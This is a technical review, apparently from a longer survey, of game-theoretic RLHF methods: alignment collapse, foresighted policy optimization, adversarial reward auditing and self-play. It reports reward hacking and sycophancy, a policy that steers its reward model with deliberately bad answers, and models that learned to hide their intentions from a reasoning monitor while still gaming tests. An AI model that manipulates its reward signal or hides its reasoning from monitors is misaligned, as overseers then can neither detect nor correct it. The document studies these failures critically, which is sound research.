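*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) makes the policy the leader in the same kind of loop. Training alternates between the policy and the reward model, so neither really moves first. The leader is the player whose updates account for the other's reaction.

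Let $\theta$ be the policy's parameters and $\phi$ the reward model's. $J(\theta,\phi)$ is the usual RLHF objective, and $L(\theta,\phi)$ is the reward model's loss on the policy's outputs. If the developers train the reward model to convergence, its parameters are $\phi^*(\theta)$, the ones that minimize $L$. A policy that anticipates this maximizes $F(\theta) = J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta))$, and the chain rule gives

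$$\nabla_\theta F = \nabla_\theta J + \left(\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\nabla_\phi J$$

To find how $\phi^*$ changes with the policy, note that $\nabla_\phi L(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = 0$ for every $\theta$, because $\phi^*$ always minimizes the loss. Differentiating this equation with respect to $\theta$ gives

$$\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} + \nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L = 0$$

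Solving for $d\phi^*/d\theta$ and substituting it into the first equation gives

$$\nabla_\theta F = \underbrace{\nabla_\theta J}_{\text{ordinary policy gradient}} - \underbrace{\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\theta}L\big)^{\!\top}\big(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\big)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J}_{\text{influence on future rewards}}$$

Algorithms such as PPO use only the first term, because they treat the reward model as fixed during each round. Gauthier and colleagues call the contribution of the second term "parameter steering". They show that including it is equivalent to ordinary training with a different reward. If the reward model learns from numerical ratings $U(y)$ by minimizing squared error, this reward is

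$$\tilde r(y) = r(y) - k(y)\big(r(y) - U(y)\big), \qquad k(y) = \bar g^{\top}H^{-1}\nabla_\phi r(y)$$

Here $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and $\bar g$ is the average of $\nabla_\phi r$ over the policy's outputs. The factor $k(y)$ measures how much the policy's average score rises when the reward model is trained to score $y$ higher.

### Alignment collapse

Gauthier and colleagues argue that dropping the second term can cause what they call alignment collapse. The policy learns to produce outputs that the reward model overrates. The developers retrain the reward model on these outputs, but by the time this corrects the error, the policy has shifted to other outputs that the reward model overrates. Retraining may then keep correcting one error after another without bringing the policy closer to what people want.

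Something similar can happen in the three-answer example. Suppose there is no KL penalty and the developers retrain the reward model each round, using only comparisons between the policy's latest answers and those of a reference that gives A, B and C equally often. If the policy always gives B, the data contain no comparisons of A with C, and the reward model ranks A first. The policy switches to A, the new data contain no comparisons of B with C, and the reward model ranks C first. After the policy switches to C, the reward model ranks B first again. The policy cycles forever, although nobody's preferences have changed.

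The main evidence for collapse comes from simulations with a known true utility. In one, the policy chose a point in ten-dimensional space, and a small neural network learned to predict the utility of the chosen points. Ordinary training first moved toward the best point and then drifted away. This drift depended heavily on the reward model and its data. Widening the network's two hidden layers from 32 to 256 units each largely eliminated the collapse. Keeping all past training data also let ordinary training approach the optimum, though increasing the number of stored examples from 1 to 500 did not reliably help. Developers may therefore be able to avoid collapse without changing the policy's objective. Training the reward model on adversarial examples is another option.

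### Does a foresighted policy correct itself?

According to Gauthier and colleagues, a policy that takes the second term into account is self-correcting, because it avoids outputs that the reward model overrates. But they also write that the same term gives a bonus to outputs that cause the reward model to overrate them. They describe sycophancy, telling people what they want to hear, as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model this way.

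The formula for $\tilde r$ shows when each claim holds. If $k(y)$ is positive, an overrated output loses reward and an underrated output gains it, so the policy corrects the reward model's errors. If $k(y)$ is negative, an overrated output gains reward.

The correction is exact if the reward model minimizes squared error, has a freely adjustable constant term, and is trained to convergence on accurate ratings of only the current policy's outputs. Its errors on those outputs then average zero, since otherwise changing the constant would reduce the loss. The policy's average score therefore equals its average true utility, so a foresighted policy cannot gain by misleading the reward model. Here $k(y)$ can be set to 1 for every output, which makes $\tilde r(y)$ equal to $U(y)$.

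Without the constant, the policy can gain from manipulation. Suppose a reward model scores every long answer as $w$ and every short answer as $-w$, and learns $w$ from the policy's outputs. Long answers are worth 0.5 to users and short ones −3.

| | Always long | 15% short |
|---|---|---|
| Learned value of $w$ | 0.5 | 0.875 |
| Policy's average score | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| Users' average utility | 0.50 | −0.03 |

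The foresighted policy gives some terrible short answers because their bad ratings train the reward model to penalize shortness, which also raises its score for long answers. If the policy always gave long answers, the reward model would overrate a short one by 2.5, and the steering term would add a 2.5 bonus for giving it. An ordinary policy, which ignores its influence on the reward model, would always give long answers. So foresight makes the outcome worse here, even though the loss has the curvature that the derivation requires.

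This reward model is artificial, but real ones don't have the guarantee either. They are usually trained on comparisons between answers, where any constant added to all the scores cancels out. In the three-answer example, suppose a foresighted policy must commit to one answer and receives that answer's score after retraining. If the developers set the reference policy's average score to zero, B scores 0.23, A scores −0.07 and C scores −0.16, so the policy stays with B and avoids the cycle. But if they set A's score to zero, B scores −0.41 and C scores 0.62, so the policy chooses C. The comparisons are the same in both cases, and in ordinary RLHF the choice of zero would not matter.

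The guarantee can also fail if the reward model trains on older outputs as well as current ones. Its errors then average to zero over all the data, so it can overrate the current outputs if it underrates the older ones. And if annotators can be fooled, even a policy that satisfies every condition maximizes their mistaken ratings instead of what is good for them.

Ordinary policy gradients omit the second term, so they give the policy no incentive to steer the reward model. Selection could still introduce one if developers run several training loops and keep the policy with the highest final score, because this favours any policy that happened to push its reward model toward generous scores.

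### Foresighted policy optimization

To prevent collapse, Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization (FPO), which adds an approximation of the missing term to the policy's objective. Computing the exact term is too expensive for a large network. FPO therefore replaces $H$ with the identity matrix and the average gradient $\bar g$ with the gradient for the output itself. It also uses the reward model's current parameters instead of waiting for it to converge. With numerical ratings, the correction is

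$$-\big(r(y) - U(y)\big)\,\|\nabla_\phi r(y)\|^2$$

The squared norm is never negative, so FPO always penalizes overrated outputs and rewards underrated ones. In the example with long and short answers, the correction would make the reward for a short answer −3, its true value. FPO corrects itself more reliably than the exact solution of the game because the approximation removes the incentive to use one output to raise the scores of others.

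This correction still requires the true utility, which developers don't have. A second version, lookahead FPO, estimates the reward model's error from its latest update. If the update lowered an output's score, the reward model was probably overrating that output.

Gauthier and colleagues tested the curvature assumption in the small simulation, and it failed at all 81 checkpoints they examined. Replacing $H$ with the identity matrix still changed the correction's direction very little, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means the same direction. This result supports only the first approximation. It doesn't test the replacement of the average gradient, which makes the correction's sign reliable.

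They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct for 500 iterations. In each iteration, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest reward, while FPO selected the one with the highest sum of reward and correction. The policy was then trained to imitate the selected answer. The preferences used to train the reward model came from a frozen copy of the starting model instead of human annotators. The standard version of FPO also used this copy's preferences to calculate the correction.

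The table shows the results on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which test whether models repeat common falsehoods. Qwen3.5-9B judged the answers without being told which method had produced them.

| Comparison | First method wins | Second method wins | Ties | First method's win rate, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPO with the annotator's preferences against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
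| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
| FPO with the annotator's preferences against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

The larger gain is hard to attribute to foresight, because the correction gave FPO direct access to the annotator's preferences when it selected answers, while ordinary training used only the reward model's scores. An ordinary method with the same access might have done just as well. Some of FPO's answers were also overly cautious. When asked to name the United Arab Emirates from a description, it replied that it had no information about such a country.

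Lookahead FPO is the fairer test because it did not use the annotator's preferences to select answers. About 93% of the time, it correctly estimated whether the reward model was too confident in an answer. But its advantage over ordinary training was small. Gauthier and colleagues report a one-sided p-value of 0.029, and a two-sided test would give about 0.057. They trained with one random seed, so the test does not account for variation between training runs.

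The artificial annotator is also a poor substitute for a person, because it rated each answer by the probability the frozen model assigned to its text, which doesn't directly measure truth or helpfulness. The comparisons leave out the starting model, so they don't show whether ordinary training made it worse. The experiment is some evidence that the correction helps, but it doesn't demonstrate alignment collapse in a language model.

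## Can a reward model that keeps learning prevent reward hacking?

Foresighted policy optimization changes the policy's objective so that the policy avoids the reward model's errors. Developers can instead keep training the reward model, so that it learns to give low scores to the outputs the policy has begun to exploit. How well this works depends mostly on where the reward model gets its information about which outputs are actually good.

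### What happens when the reward model stays fixed

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, made the first systematic measurement of the problem. A fixed "gold" reward model took the place of human annotators, so they could measure true quality at every stage of training. As a policy optimized against an ordinary reward model, its gold score rose at first and then fell. The gain in gold score from reinforcement learning followed the formula

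$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

where the constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data it learned from. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $\log d = a/b - 1$. If the formula continues to hold beyond the peak, a policy with four times the peak's KL divergence keeps only 61% of the gain, and one with 7.4 times the divergence keeps none of it.

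Larger policies performed better overall and gained less from the training, but their gold scores peaked at about the same divergence.

The decline also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports it for methods such as DPO, with GPT-4's judgments as the measure of true quality. The same formula fitted those results with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for length changed the trade-off between quality and divergence but did not stop the decline. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) develops a theory in which the policy's divergence and the amount of preference data are separate limits, whereas earlier work often took the reward model as given.

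The decline can be gradual or sudden. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained Llama-3.1-8B in three settings. When the policy exploited a bias toward long answers, true performance peaked early and then fell. With sycophancy, reward and true performance rose together for a long time before diverging. In programming tasks, performance collapsed below the starting model's once the policy learned to exploit the tests.

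*CoRe* (2026), a paper on video generation, attributes such failures to a lack of training data on the new kinds of output that optimization produces. Its remedy is to keep refitting the reward model on the generator's current output.

### Making the reward model an opponent

*Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2023) turns this refitting into the contest from inverse reinforcement learning, with "golden" human responses as the examples. With the usual KL penalty, the objective is

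$$\min_{r}\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)] - \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\mathrm{gold}}[r(y)] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The method extends RLHF by making new training data for the reward model without new human labels. It pairs each of the policy's answers with the golden response to the same prompt and treats the golden response as preferred. The reward model can learn from these pairs with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss.

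The pairs need no extra labeling, but some are wrong because the policy's answer is always treated as worse than the golden response, even when it is better.

If the reward player can choose any scores and has no other data to fit, the policy ends up matching the golden responses, as in SPIN. In the three-answer example, if each annotator writes their favourite answer, the policy gives A 35% of the time, B 40% and C 25%. If all the annotators came from the first group, it would always give A.

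In experiments with Alpaca and LLaMA-2 on a dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, the reward model's accuracy kept improving without additional preference data. The resulting policies gave better responses than those trained with DPO and two other baselines.

### Training both models at once

*Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025) trained small models on mathematics problems with known answers. The rule-based program Math-Verify can check such answers, but it is strict about their format. On a set of labelled solutions, 96% of those it accepted were correct, but it accepted only 63% of the correct ones. A learned reward model that also takes the reference answer as input was more accurate overall (89% against 80%), but a policy can exploit it.

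Cooper uses the program Math-Verify to keep the policy from exploiting the reward model. In each training step, the policy writes 16 solutions per problem and learns from the reward model's scores. The reward model then learns from a pair of solutions. One is a policy solution that Math-Verify accepts, and the other is a version of it that an assistant model has rewritten to reach a wrong answer. Math-Verify must reject the rewritten version.

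The table gives accuracy on MATH500, one of five mathematics benchmarks, and the average over all five.

| Source of the reward | Qwen2.5-1.5B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-1.5B, average | Llama-3.2-1B, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 54.6% | 54.9% | 38.5% |
| Math-Verify | 57.6% | 57.5% | 42.2% |
| Fixed reward model | 29.7% | 29.2% | 24.8% |
| Cooper | 58.1% | 58.0% | 42.7% |

It is unclear how much accuracy Qwen lost with the fixed reward model. Hong and colleagues describe a drop on MATH500 from about 58% to below 52% at around step 120, much smaller than the drop in the table. They also give an average of 38.9%, but the five scores in their results average 29.2%. In any case, the fixed reward model left both policies worse than they started. As Qwen's accuracy fell, its average training reward jumped to nearly 1, while the average under Cooper stayed around 0.5.

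Cooper's lead over Math-Verify alone was only about half a percentage point with either model, which could easily be chance. Cooper relies on Math-Verify to determine which solutions are correct, so the experiment shows that a reliable checker can make a learned reward model safe to optimize, but gives little evidence that the learned model is worth adding. It is also unclear how Cooper prevents the exploits. The wrong solutions in its training pairs come from the assistant model, so the reward model never learns directly from an exploit that the policy has found. The reward model's accuracy on labelled solutions stayed near 89.7% throughout, so this kind of accuracy is a poor measure of how easily a policy can exploit a reward model.

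Wu, Brade and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*, trained a policy to add chords to a melody while a musician is still playing it. They had no program that could check the chords, so they used a learned reward that measures how well the chords fit the melody. Policies exploit this reward by repeating a few safe chords. One musician complained that an earlier system of this kind "just keeps giving me the same two chords".

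To discourage repetition, they trained a discriminator, a network that estimates the probability $D(y)$ that a chord sequence $y$ comes from a human-composed song rather than from the policy. The policy receives an extra reward of $-\log(1-D(y))$. Nobody has to label the policy's output because the human-composed songs serve as ground truth. These songs show what chord sequences normally look like, but they don't show whether a sequence suits the melody, so the original reward is still necessary.

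In simulations, removing only the discriminator made the chords less varied. Twelve experienced musicians tried the full system and two others, and gave the full system the highest average rating on all three questions. Its advantage over ReaLchords, a reinforcement learning system without a discriminator, was statistically significant for speed of adaptation and for the musicians' sense of control. But ReaLchords had also learned from less data and had no bonus for varied output, so the simulations are better evidence of the discriminator's effect than the ratings.

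### Training against an attacker first

Beigi and colleagues use an adversarial game to prepare for RLHF, and they leave the reward model itself frozen. They train a policy called the Hacker to find its weaknesses. A second network, the Auditor, reads the reward model's internal activations and estimates the probability $A(y)$ that a response is genuine and not an exploit. The Hacker maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(y) + \lambda\log A(y)\big] - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\|\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

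so it gains from responses that score well and escape detection. The Auditor learns to separate the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred in the original comparison data, which Beigi and colleagues also checked against measures specific to each task.

Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may really be good. Beigi and colleagues identify likely exploits by looking for responses that outscore the one people preferred. They also compare activations and favour responses whose activations differ from the rejected response's in a different direction than the preferred response's do.

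The Auditor then stops learning, and a new policy trains on the reward $r(y)A(y)^\gamma$. In a test where the reward model scored genuine responses and exploits almost equally, the Auditor's estimates $A$ averaged 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits. With $\gamma = 2$, a response with $A = 0.89$ keeps 79% of its reward and one with $A = 0.21$ keeps 4%. The multiplication makes sense only for positive rewards, because it would raise an exploit's negative reward toward zero.

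The table shows the results for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Training | Sycophancy rate | Answer length in tokens | Programming tasks gamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RLHF | 34.1% | 142 | 3.8% |
| RLHF without a KL penalty | 67.6% | 341 | 56.9% |
| RLHF with a KL penalty | 53.8% | 261 | 43.7% |
| Reward model retrained on the Hacker's responses | 43.1% | 184 | 32.3% |
| Auditor | 36.4% | 157 | 18.4% |

In the sycophancy setting, the Auditor preserved nearly all of RLHF's gain in helpfulness, which was 78.6 with the Auditor, 79.2 for RLHF without a penalty and 44.8 before RLHF. Beigi and colleagues argue that the Auditor outperformed the retrained reward model because retraining is a one-time fix, while the Auditor acts throughout training. But the Auditor no longer learns during RLHF either. Its advantage more plausibly comes from using activations instead of a single score, and from having trained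 against a Hacker that kept changing. The experiment therefore supports adversarial training before RLHF, but doesn't show whether continued learning during RLHF would help further.

Exploits also carried over between settings more easily than defences did. Training a Hacker only to game programming tests raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%. Auditors transferred well between sycophancy and length, but much less well to or from programming. Their scores when programming was involved were between 0.55 and 0.62, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect detection.

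*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) applies adversarial training to a reward model that judges each step of a solution. A generator tries to turn a correct step into a plausible error.

| Generator's step | Reward model's verdict | Generator's payoff | Reward model's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Correct | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 1 |
| Correct | Correct | −1 | 1 |
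| Correct | Wrong | −1 | −1 |

The generator always gets a higher payoff for introducing an error than for writing a correct step, even if the reward model detects the error. A reward model trained only on the generator's steps could therefore win by rejecting everything. To prevent this, half of its training data consists of genuine correct steps.

A program labels the generator's step as correct or incorrect by comparing it with a reference solution, looking at similarity in wording, names and numbers, and the order of operations. If the program marks an unusual but valid step as an error, both players learn from an incorrect label.

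Juneja and colleagues used the trained reward model to choose among a solver's candidate steps at test time. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing reward model. A plain average of the five mathematics benchmarks in their main comparison gives a smaller lead of 1.8 to 2.9 points, depending on the solver, over ReST-MCTS, the best trained competitor there. There was no gain on MATH500, which most resembles the training data, so the benefit came from less familiar problems. They didn't train a policy against this reward model, so the experiment doesn't test whether it resists reward hacking.

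Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, alter responses without a learned attacker. They add typing errors, swap words, insert irrelevant sentences or slightly shift the numbers that represent each token. They train the reward model on preference labels as usual, but also penalize it for scoring a response with altered text higher than the original. The ground truth is therefore the preference labels plus the assumption that such changes never improve a response.

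When many edits were allowed, simple text changes could make a rejected response score higher than the preferred one 93.3% of the time before this training and 62.7% afterwards. Swaps that fit the context still succeeded 97.0% of the time, down from 99.3%. The reward model's average benchmark accuracy did not improve (63.3% before, 62.9% afterwards).

Tamber and colleagues then froze a larger reward model trained in the same way and used it for RLHF with Llama-3.1-8B. Under the weaker of two KL penalties, the resulting policy won 46.5% of comparisons with a policy trained on an ordinary reward model and lost 42.5%. Under the stronger penalty, it won 45.8% and lost 38.9%. The policy also tended to stay closer to the reference model. The judge was another language model, so these results are indirect evidence of less reward hacking.

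### Keeping the two players in step

An opponent that learns too quickly can leave the policy with little to learn from. Suppose the discriminator in the music experiment gives two chord sequences probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 of being human. Their rewards are 0.51 and 0.92, so training clearly favors sequences like the second. If the discriminator improves until it gives them probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002, the rewards differ by only 0.001. Algorithms such as GRPO, which divide rewards by their spread within a group, would enlarge this difference, but by then the difference may be mostly noise.

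Wu and colleagues therefore slow the discriminator down. For the first 200 steps, it updates once for every five policy updates. After that, it updates only when the policy's average reward from the discriminator over the last three updates exceeds 1, which is the reward for a sequence that the discriminator gives a 63% probability of being human-written. Beigi and colleagues use a similar rule for the Auditor. But an opponent that learns too slowly misses new exploits.

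A moving reward can also make training unstable, even if the reward model learns perfectly from its data. Take the three-answer example again, with golden responses that are 35% A, 40% B and 25% C. In each round, the reward model learns only from pairs of a golden response and a response from the current policy. The exact Bradley-Terry solution for these pairs is

$$r_t(y) = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{gold}}(y)}{\pi_t(y)} + \text{constant}$$

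so answers that the policy gives too rarely get high scores. If developers then fully optimize the policy with a KL penalty toward a uniform reference, the next policy is proportional to $(p_{\mathrm{gold}}/\pi_t)^{1/\beta}$. At beta = 0.1, a policy that starts with equal probabilities gives B 79% of the time after one round. It almost always gives C after two rounds and almost always gives B after three.

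At beta = 1, the policy matches the golden proportions exactly after the first round. The reward model cannot then distinguish the policy's responses from the golden ones, so it gives every answer the same score. With no difference in reward to oppose it, the KL penalty returns the policy to the reference, and the cycle repeats. Smaller updates would reduce these swings, as would a penalty for moving away from the current policy, which SPIN uses.

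Beigi et al. and Juneja et al. keep examples from earlier attackers so that old exploits do not start working again after the reward model or Auditor changes. This resembles training against the average of past policies, which converges in the preference game even when the latest policy keeps cycling. The Hacker also plays against a slowly changing copy of the Auditor, which takes about 140 updates to move halfway to a new version.

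Juneja and colleagues update each player with twice the current gradient minus the previous one, which has a similar effect to looking ahead before stepping. They argue that the game converges at a linear rate because KL and entropy terms make each player's objective strongly concave in its own strategy. Strong concavity would be enough in a zero-sum game, where the players' effects on each other cancel. But the payoffs in Juneja and colleagues' game don't sum to a constant, so the KL and entropy terms would also have to outweigh the effects that don't cancel, and the argument doesn't show that they do. Juneja and colleagues don't claim that training finds the equilibrium.

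### When the exploit is only better hidden

The game between the Hacker and the Auditor can stabilize on an exploit that nobody has detected. A response that scores well and passes as genuine earns the Hacker the maximum reward. If the ground truth also fails to mark the response as an exploit, the Auditor has no incentive to change either. The training curves would then look the same as if training had removed the exploit.

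The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes this as convergence on shared blind spots. Its clearest example is an experiment by Baker and colleagues with models that write code. A monitor that read the models' written reasoning detected reward hacking better than one that saw only their actions. But when training began to reward the models for satisfying the monitor, they learned to keep their intentions out of the written reasoning while continuing to exploit the tests. The monitor then reported less hacking, although the models' behaviour had not improved.

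The danger is greater if the reward model learns only from its own judgments or the policy's. According to Wang and colleagues, URPO, a method that trains one model as both policy and judge, often failed to develop a reliable judge from self-generated rewards alone and still needed human preference data. They also cite Wolf and colleagues, who found that repeatedly refreshing the reward model reduced over-optimization only with certain ways of updating it and carrying data over between rounds.

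These methods can therefore correct only the errors that their source of truth can detect. Math-Verify can detect a wrong final answer but not invalid reasoning behind a correct one, and a collection of songs can help detect an unusual chord sequence but not a dull one. *Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (2026) extends joint training to the written criteria used to grade open-ended answers, which no program can verify. Developers would need to test such a system with judgments that neither player has trained on, such as new human ratings of the policy's highest-scoring answers.

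## What happens when models train against each other on tasks they create?

So far the prompts have come from a fixed dataset. If another model supplies them, choosing the task becomes a move in the game. The task may be a board game position, a programming puzzle or a request designed to provoke an unsafe answer. The rewards are usually verifiable, so this kind of self-play needs few or no human labels. Unlike in the preference game, the two players often have different roles and payoffs.

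### Zero-sum language games

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker and a simple negotiation. One network plays both sides, and the prompt specifies which side it is on. At each turn, it writes its reasoning and then a move, which creates the position the other side plays from. The network learns with REINFORCE from a final reward of 1 for the winner and −1 for the loser, or 0 for both after a draw.

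Since the two rewards always add up to zero, their average is zero however well the network plays. A single baseline for both sides would therefore ignore any advantage of moving first. SPIRAL instead keeps a running average $b_{G,p}$ of the reward $R_p$ for each game $G$ and role $p$, and subtracts it from the reward:

$$b_{G,p} \leftarrow \alpha\, b_{G,p} + (1-\alpha)R_p, \qquad A_{G,p} = R_p - b_{G,p}$$

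Suppose the player who moves first earns 0.4 on average and the other player earns −0.4. Subtracting each player's average from the reward of 1 for winning makes a win count as 0.6 for the first player and 1.4 for the second, so winning from the weaker position gets more credit. Without these separate baselines, the updates were so noisy that the model's reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost none, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the score rose from 40% to 47%.

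The table shows average scores on eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, none of which involves the games. The middle column gives the scores of models trained to imitate 25,000 games played by a larger model, Qwen3-32B.

| Starting model | Before | After imitating games | After SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0% | 39.7% | 44.5% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5% | 46.1% | 49.6% |
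| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8% | 27.0% | 33.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9% | 25.0% | 25.9% |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4% | 58.3% | 61.8% |

The three base models gained 8 to 10.5 points, but the two already fine-tuned models gained only 2.0 and 1.4. Almost any fine-tuning that teaches a base model to work through a problem and finish with an answer may raise its scores, so part of the base models' gains may have little to do with games. This is consistent with the results of games against Gemini-2.0-Flash, where the base model won 18.7% on average, an ordinary instruction-tuned model 57.6%, and the SPIRAL model 59.5%.

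Liu and colleagues argue that the games teach habits that carry over to mathematics. They used GPT-4.1 to identify these habits in the trained model's reasoning. Late in training, case-by-case analysis appeared in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, while expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of games and 28% of solutions. So the trained model reasons in similar ways in both settings, but the games may not be the cause.

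The comparison with fixed opponents is stronger evidence for self-play. A model that played only against Gemini-2.0-Flash-Lite raised its win rate from 0% to 62.5%, but its reasoning scores levelled off once it found strategies that beat this opponent. The self-play model kept improving. It won 51% to 52% of games against its version from 16 steps earlier, which the paper presents as a steady challenge. That figure alone is weak evidence of progress, because a policy that cycles around an equilibrium can also win about half its games against its recent versions.

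Three games offer limited variety, so *GAMESMITH* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used language models to write more. Fixed code assigns the rewards and controls what each player can see, while a model writes the functions that determine which moves are legal, what they do and who has won. A second model from a different family then independently implements the same written rules. If the two versions produce different outcomes in any test, the system rejects the game. This process produced 26 new games, and changes to rules, size and notation brought the corpus to 336 variants.

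With so many variants, a training run plays each one only a few times, which is too few for a reliable running average. GameSmith therefore uses the baseline

$$b = \frac{K\bar R + \kappa m}{K+\kappa}$$

where $\bar R$ is the average result of the $K$ other plays of the same game from the same side in the current batch. The term $m$ is a prediction from the game's features, fitted to earlier results from the whole corpus, and $\kappa$ sets its weight. With five plays of a game and $\kappa = 4$, the average and the prediction count equally.

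Qwen3-4B-Base initially averaged 45.5% on 13 reasoning benchmarks. Training it to imitate games that Qwen3-32B played against itself raised the average to 62.5%, and self-play then raised it to 64.9%. So 17.0 of the 19.4 points gained came from imitating a stronger model and only 2.4 from self-play. The new games also made a modest difference. Imitating the same amount of text from SPIRAL's three games gave 60.6%, and imitating Qwen3-32B data that involved no games gave 60.8%.

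### What should a task setter earn?

In other systems, a proposer writes a task and a solver attempts it. Let $p$ be the solve rate, the probability that an attempt succeeds. If the solver earns $p$ and the game is zero-sum, the proposer does best when $p$ is zero. It can make a task unsolvable by leaving out necessary information or asking for something contradictory. Every attempt then gets the same reward, so an algorithm that learns by comparing attempts learns nothing. A proposer that shares the solver's payoff instead has an incentive to set tasks that the solver can already solve easily.

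A payoff of $p(1-p)$ avoids both extremes. It equals the variance of a reward that is 1 for success and 0 for failure. It also measures how strongly a task can affect the solver. Suppose a single adjustable number $z$ determines the solve rate through $p = \sigma(z)$. The slope of the solver's expected reward is then

$$\frac{dp}{dz} = p(1-p)$$

so the learning signal vanishes for tasks that the solver always or never solves, and it is strongest at a solve rate of one half. The table compares this payoff with some others.

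| | Solve rate 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, $p$ | 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Hostile proposer, $1-p$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Proposer paid $p(1-p)$ | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Absolute Zero's proposer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Proposer paid for closeness to 0.5 | 0 | 0.20 | 1 | 0.20 |

The game is general-sum when the proposer's payoff is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the solver's success rate on a task. Both players gain if $p$ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, but a rise from 0.5 to 0.9 helps the solver and hurts the proposer, which then has a reason to look for harder tasks. Because the game isn't zero-sum, the minimax theorem doesn't apply, nor does the guarantee that the average of many rounds of self-play approaches equilibrium.

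*Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses the hostile payoff but sets it to zero if all attempts fail. The system estimates the solve rate from a limited number of attempts, so a hard task often produces no successes and earns the proposer nothing. For a task with solve rate $p$, the proposer's average payoff with $n$ attempts is $(1-p) - (1-p)^n$. With eight attempts, this is highest at a solve rate of about 26%. If the solve rate were measured exactly, the payoff would favour tasks with a solve rate barely above zero.

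### Models that set and solve their own tasks

Absolute Zero trains one network as both proposer and solver, using tasks about short programs. The proposer sees some of its earlier tasks and writes a different one. For example, it may write a program and an input, and Python runs the program on that input to get the correct output. The solver has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that gives a certain output, or work out the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Python also checks the solver's answer.

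The paper's objective adds the proposer's and solver's payoffs and maximizes the total over the shared network. Taken literally, this could reward the solver for failing, since failures raise the proposer's payoff. In training, however, each response receives only the reward for its own role, so the two roles remain separate players even though they share parameters.

Zhao and colleagues report that after training only on coding tasks, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model gained an average of 10.9 points in mathematics, and its coding version gained 15.2. Larger coding models gained more overall, from 5.7 points at 3 billion parameters to 13.2 at 14 billion. The paper's "zero data" refers only to this stage of training, because the starting models had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

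When no program can check an answer, *Self-Questioning Language Models* (Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2025) rewards the solver for agreeing with the most common answer among several of its attempts. The proposer earns a reward of 1 if some but not all of the attempts agree. For programming tasks, the proposer instead writes unit tests to check the solver's answers. The only human input is a prompt that names the topic.

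| | Multiplication | Linear equations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 79.1% | 44.0% | 32.0% |
| Reward for correct format only | 82.6% | 55.3% | – |
| Self-play | 94.8% | 60.0% | 39.1% |

On linear equations, rewarding only the format produced 11.3 of the 16 points gained. Self-play mattered much more for multiplication. Majority voting works only if the solver's most common answer is usually right. If the solver gives one wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40% of the time, the vote will usually reinforce the wrong answer.

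R-Zero also has no external check. *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution* (2026) explains that R-Zero's proposer learns from how much the solver agrees with itself, which is meant to keep tasks at the edge of the solver's ability. In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tried a similar payoff in Absolute Zero that peaks when the solver succeeds 50% of the time. Final accuracy fell by 2%, so the exact shape of the payoff may matter less than the rest of the system.

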